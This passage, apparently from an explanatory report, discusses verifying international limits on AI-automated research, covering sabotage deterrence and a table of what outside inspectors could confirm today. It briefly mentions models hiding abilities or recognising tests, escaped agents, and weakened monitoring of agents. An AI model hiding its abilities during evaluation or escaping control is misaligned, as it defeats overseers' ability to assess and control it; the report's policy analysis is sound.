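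In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued that states would struggle to tell how close a rival was to superintelligence. They could miss a breakthrough that came from better algorithms rather than a larger data centre, or attack a project that was no threat. Automated research makes both mistakes more likely. A laboratory may move from delegated to AI-directed research by changing its agents' permissions, which would not be visible from outside.

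A state may hold back if it thinks sabotage is likely, even if it is not certain. Deterrence could also give states more time to negotiate. But repeated sabotage would give both sides reason to hide their research and protect it more heavily, which would make inspection harder. Damage to a monitoring system could even leave a laboratory with less control over its agents.

### What inspectors could confirm today

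An agreement signed in December 2026 would have to rely on methods that exist now. The table covers the facts that most of the proposed limits depend on.

| Fact in question | Could an outsider confirm it today? |
|---|---|
| Whether a country has a data centre large enough for the biggest training runs | Usually, from satellite images, power supplies and chip sales, though smaller sites are easier to hide |
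| How much computing power went into a particular model | Only roughly, without the company's records |
| What a released model can do | Largely, by testing it, although it may hide abilities or recognise the test |
| What an unreleased model can do | Only if the company or its government allows access |
| Whether a model's perplexity is below an agreed limit | No, because companies have no common set of texts and no auditor to check for cheating |
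| Whether a company has kept a new model out of its research for 60 days | Only with inspectors who can read the company's access logs |
| How much of the research AI does | Only from figures that companies choose to share |
| Whether people still control the research | Not reliably, even with access, because inspectors would also have to judge how well staff understood what they approved |

Sarma and colleagues found no systematic reporting on how much AI research is automated, how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs, or how many improvements come from AI's ideas. Governments could require the first two figures without new technology, but they would need auditors to check the figures. China and the United States would also each have to decide how much to let the other see.

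Burnham's rule is therefore among the hardest to verify, although it is also among the easiest to endorse. Two governments could start by declaring data centres, counting chips and warning each other quickly about escaped agents, since these measures reveal fewer secrets. To confirm that people control AI research, inspectors would need to work inside the laboratories, as METR did at Anthropic. But METR and Anthropic are both American, and Anthropic consented. No government has yet offered a rival's inspectors similar access.
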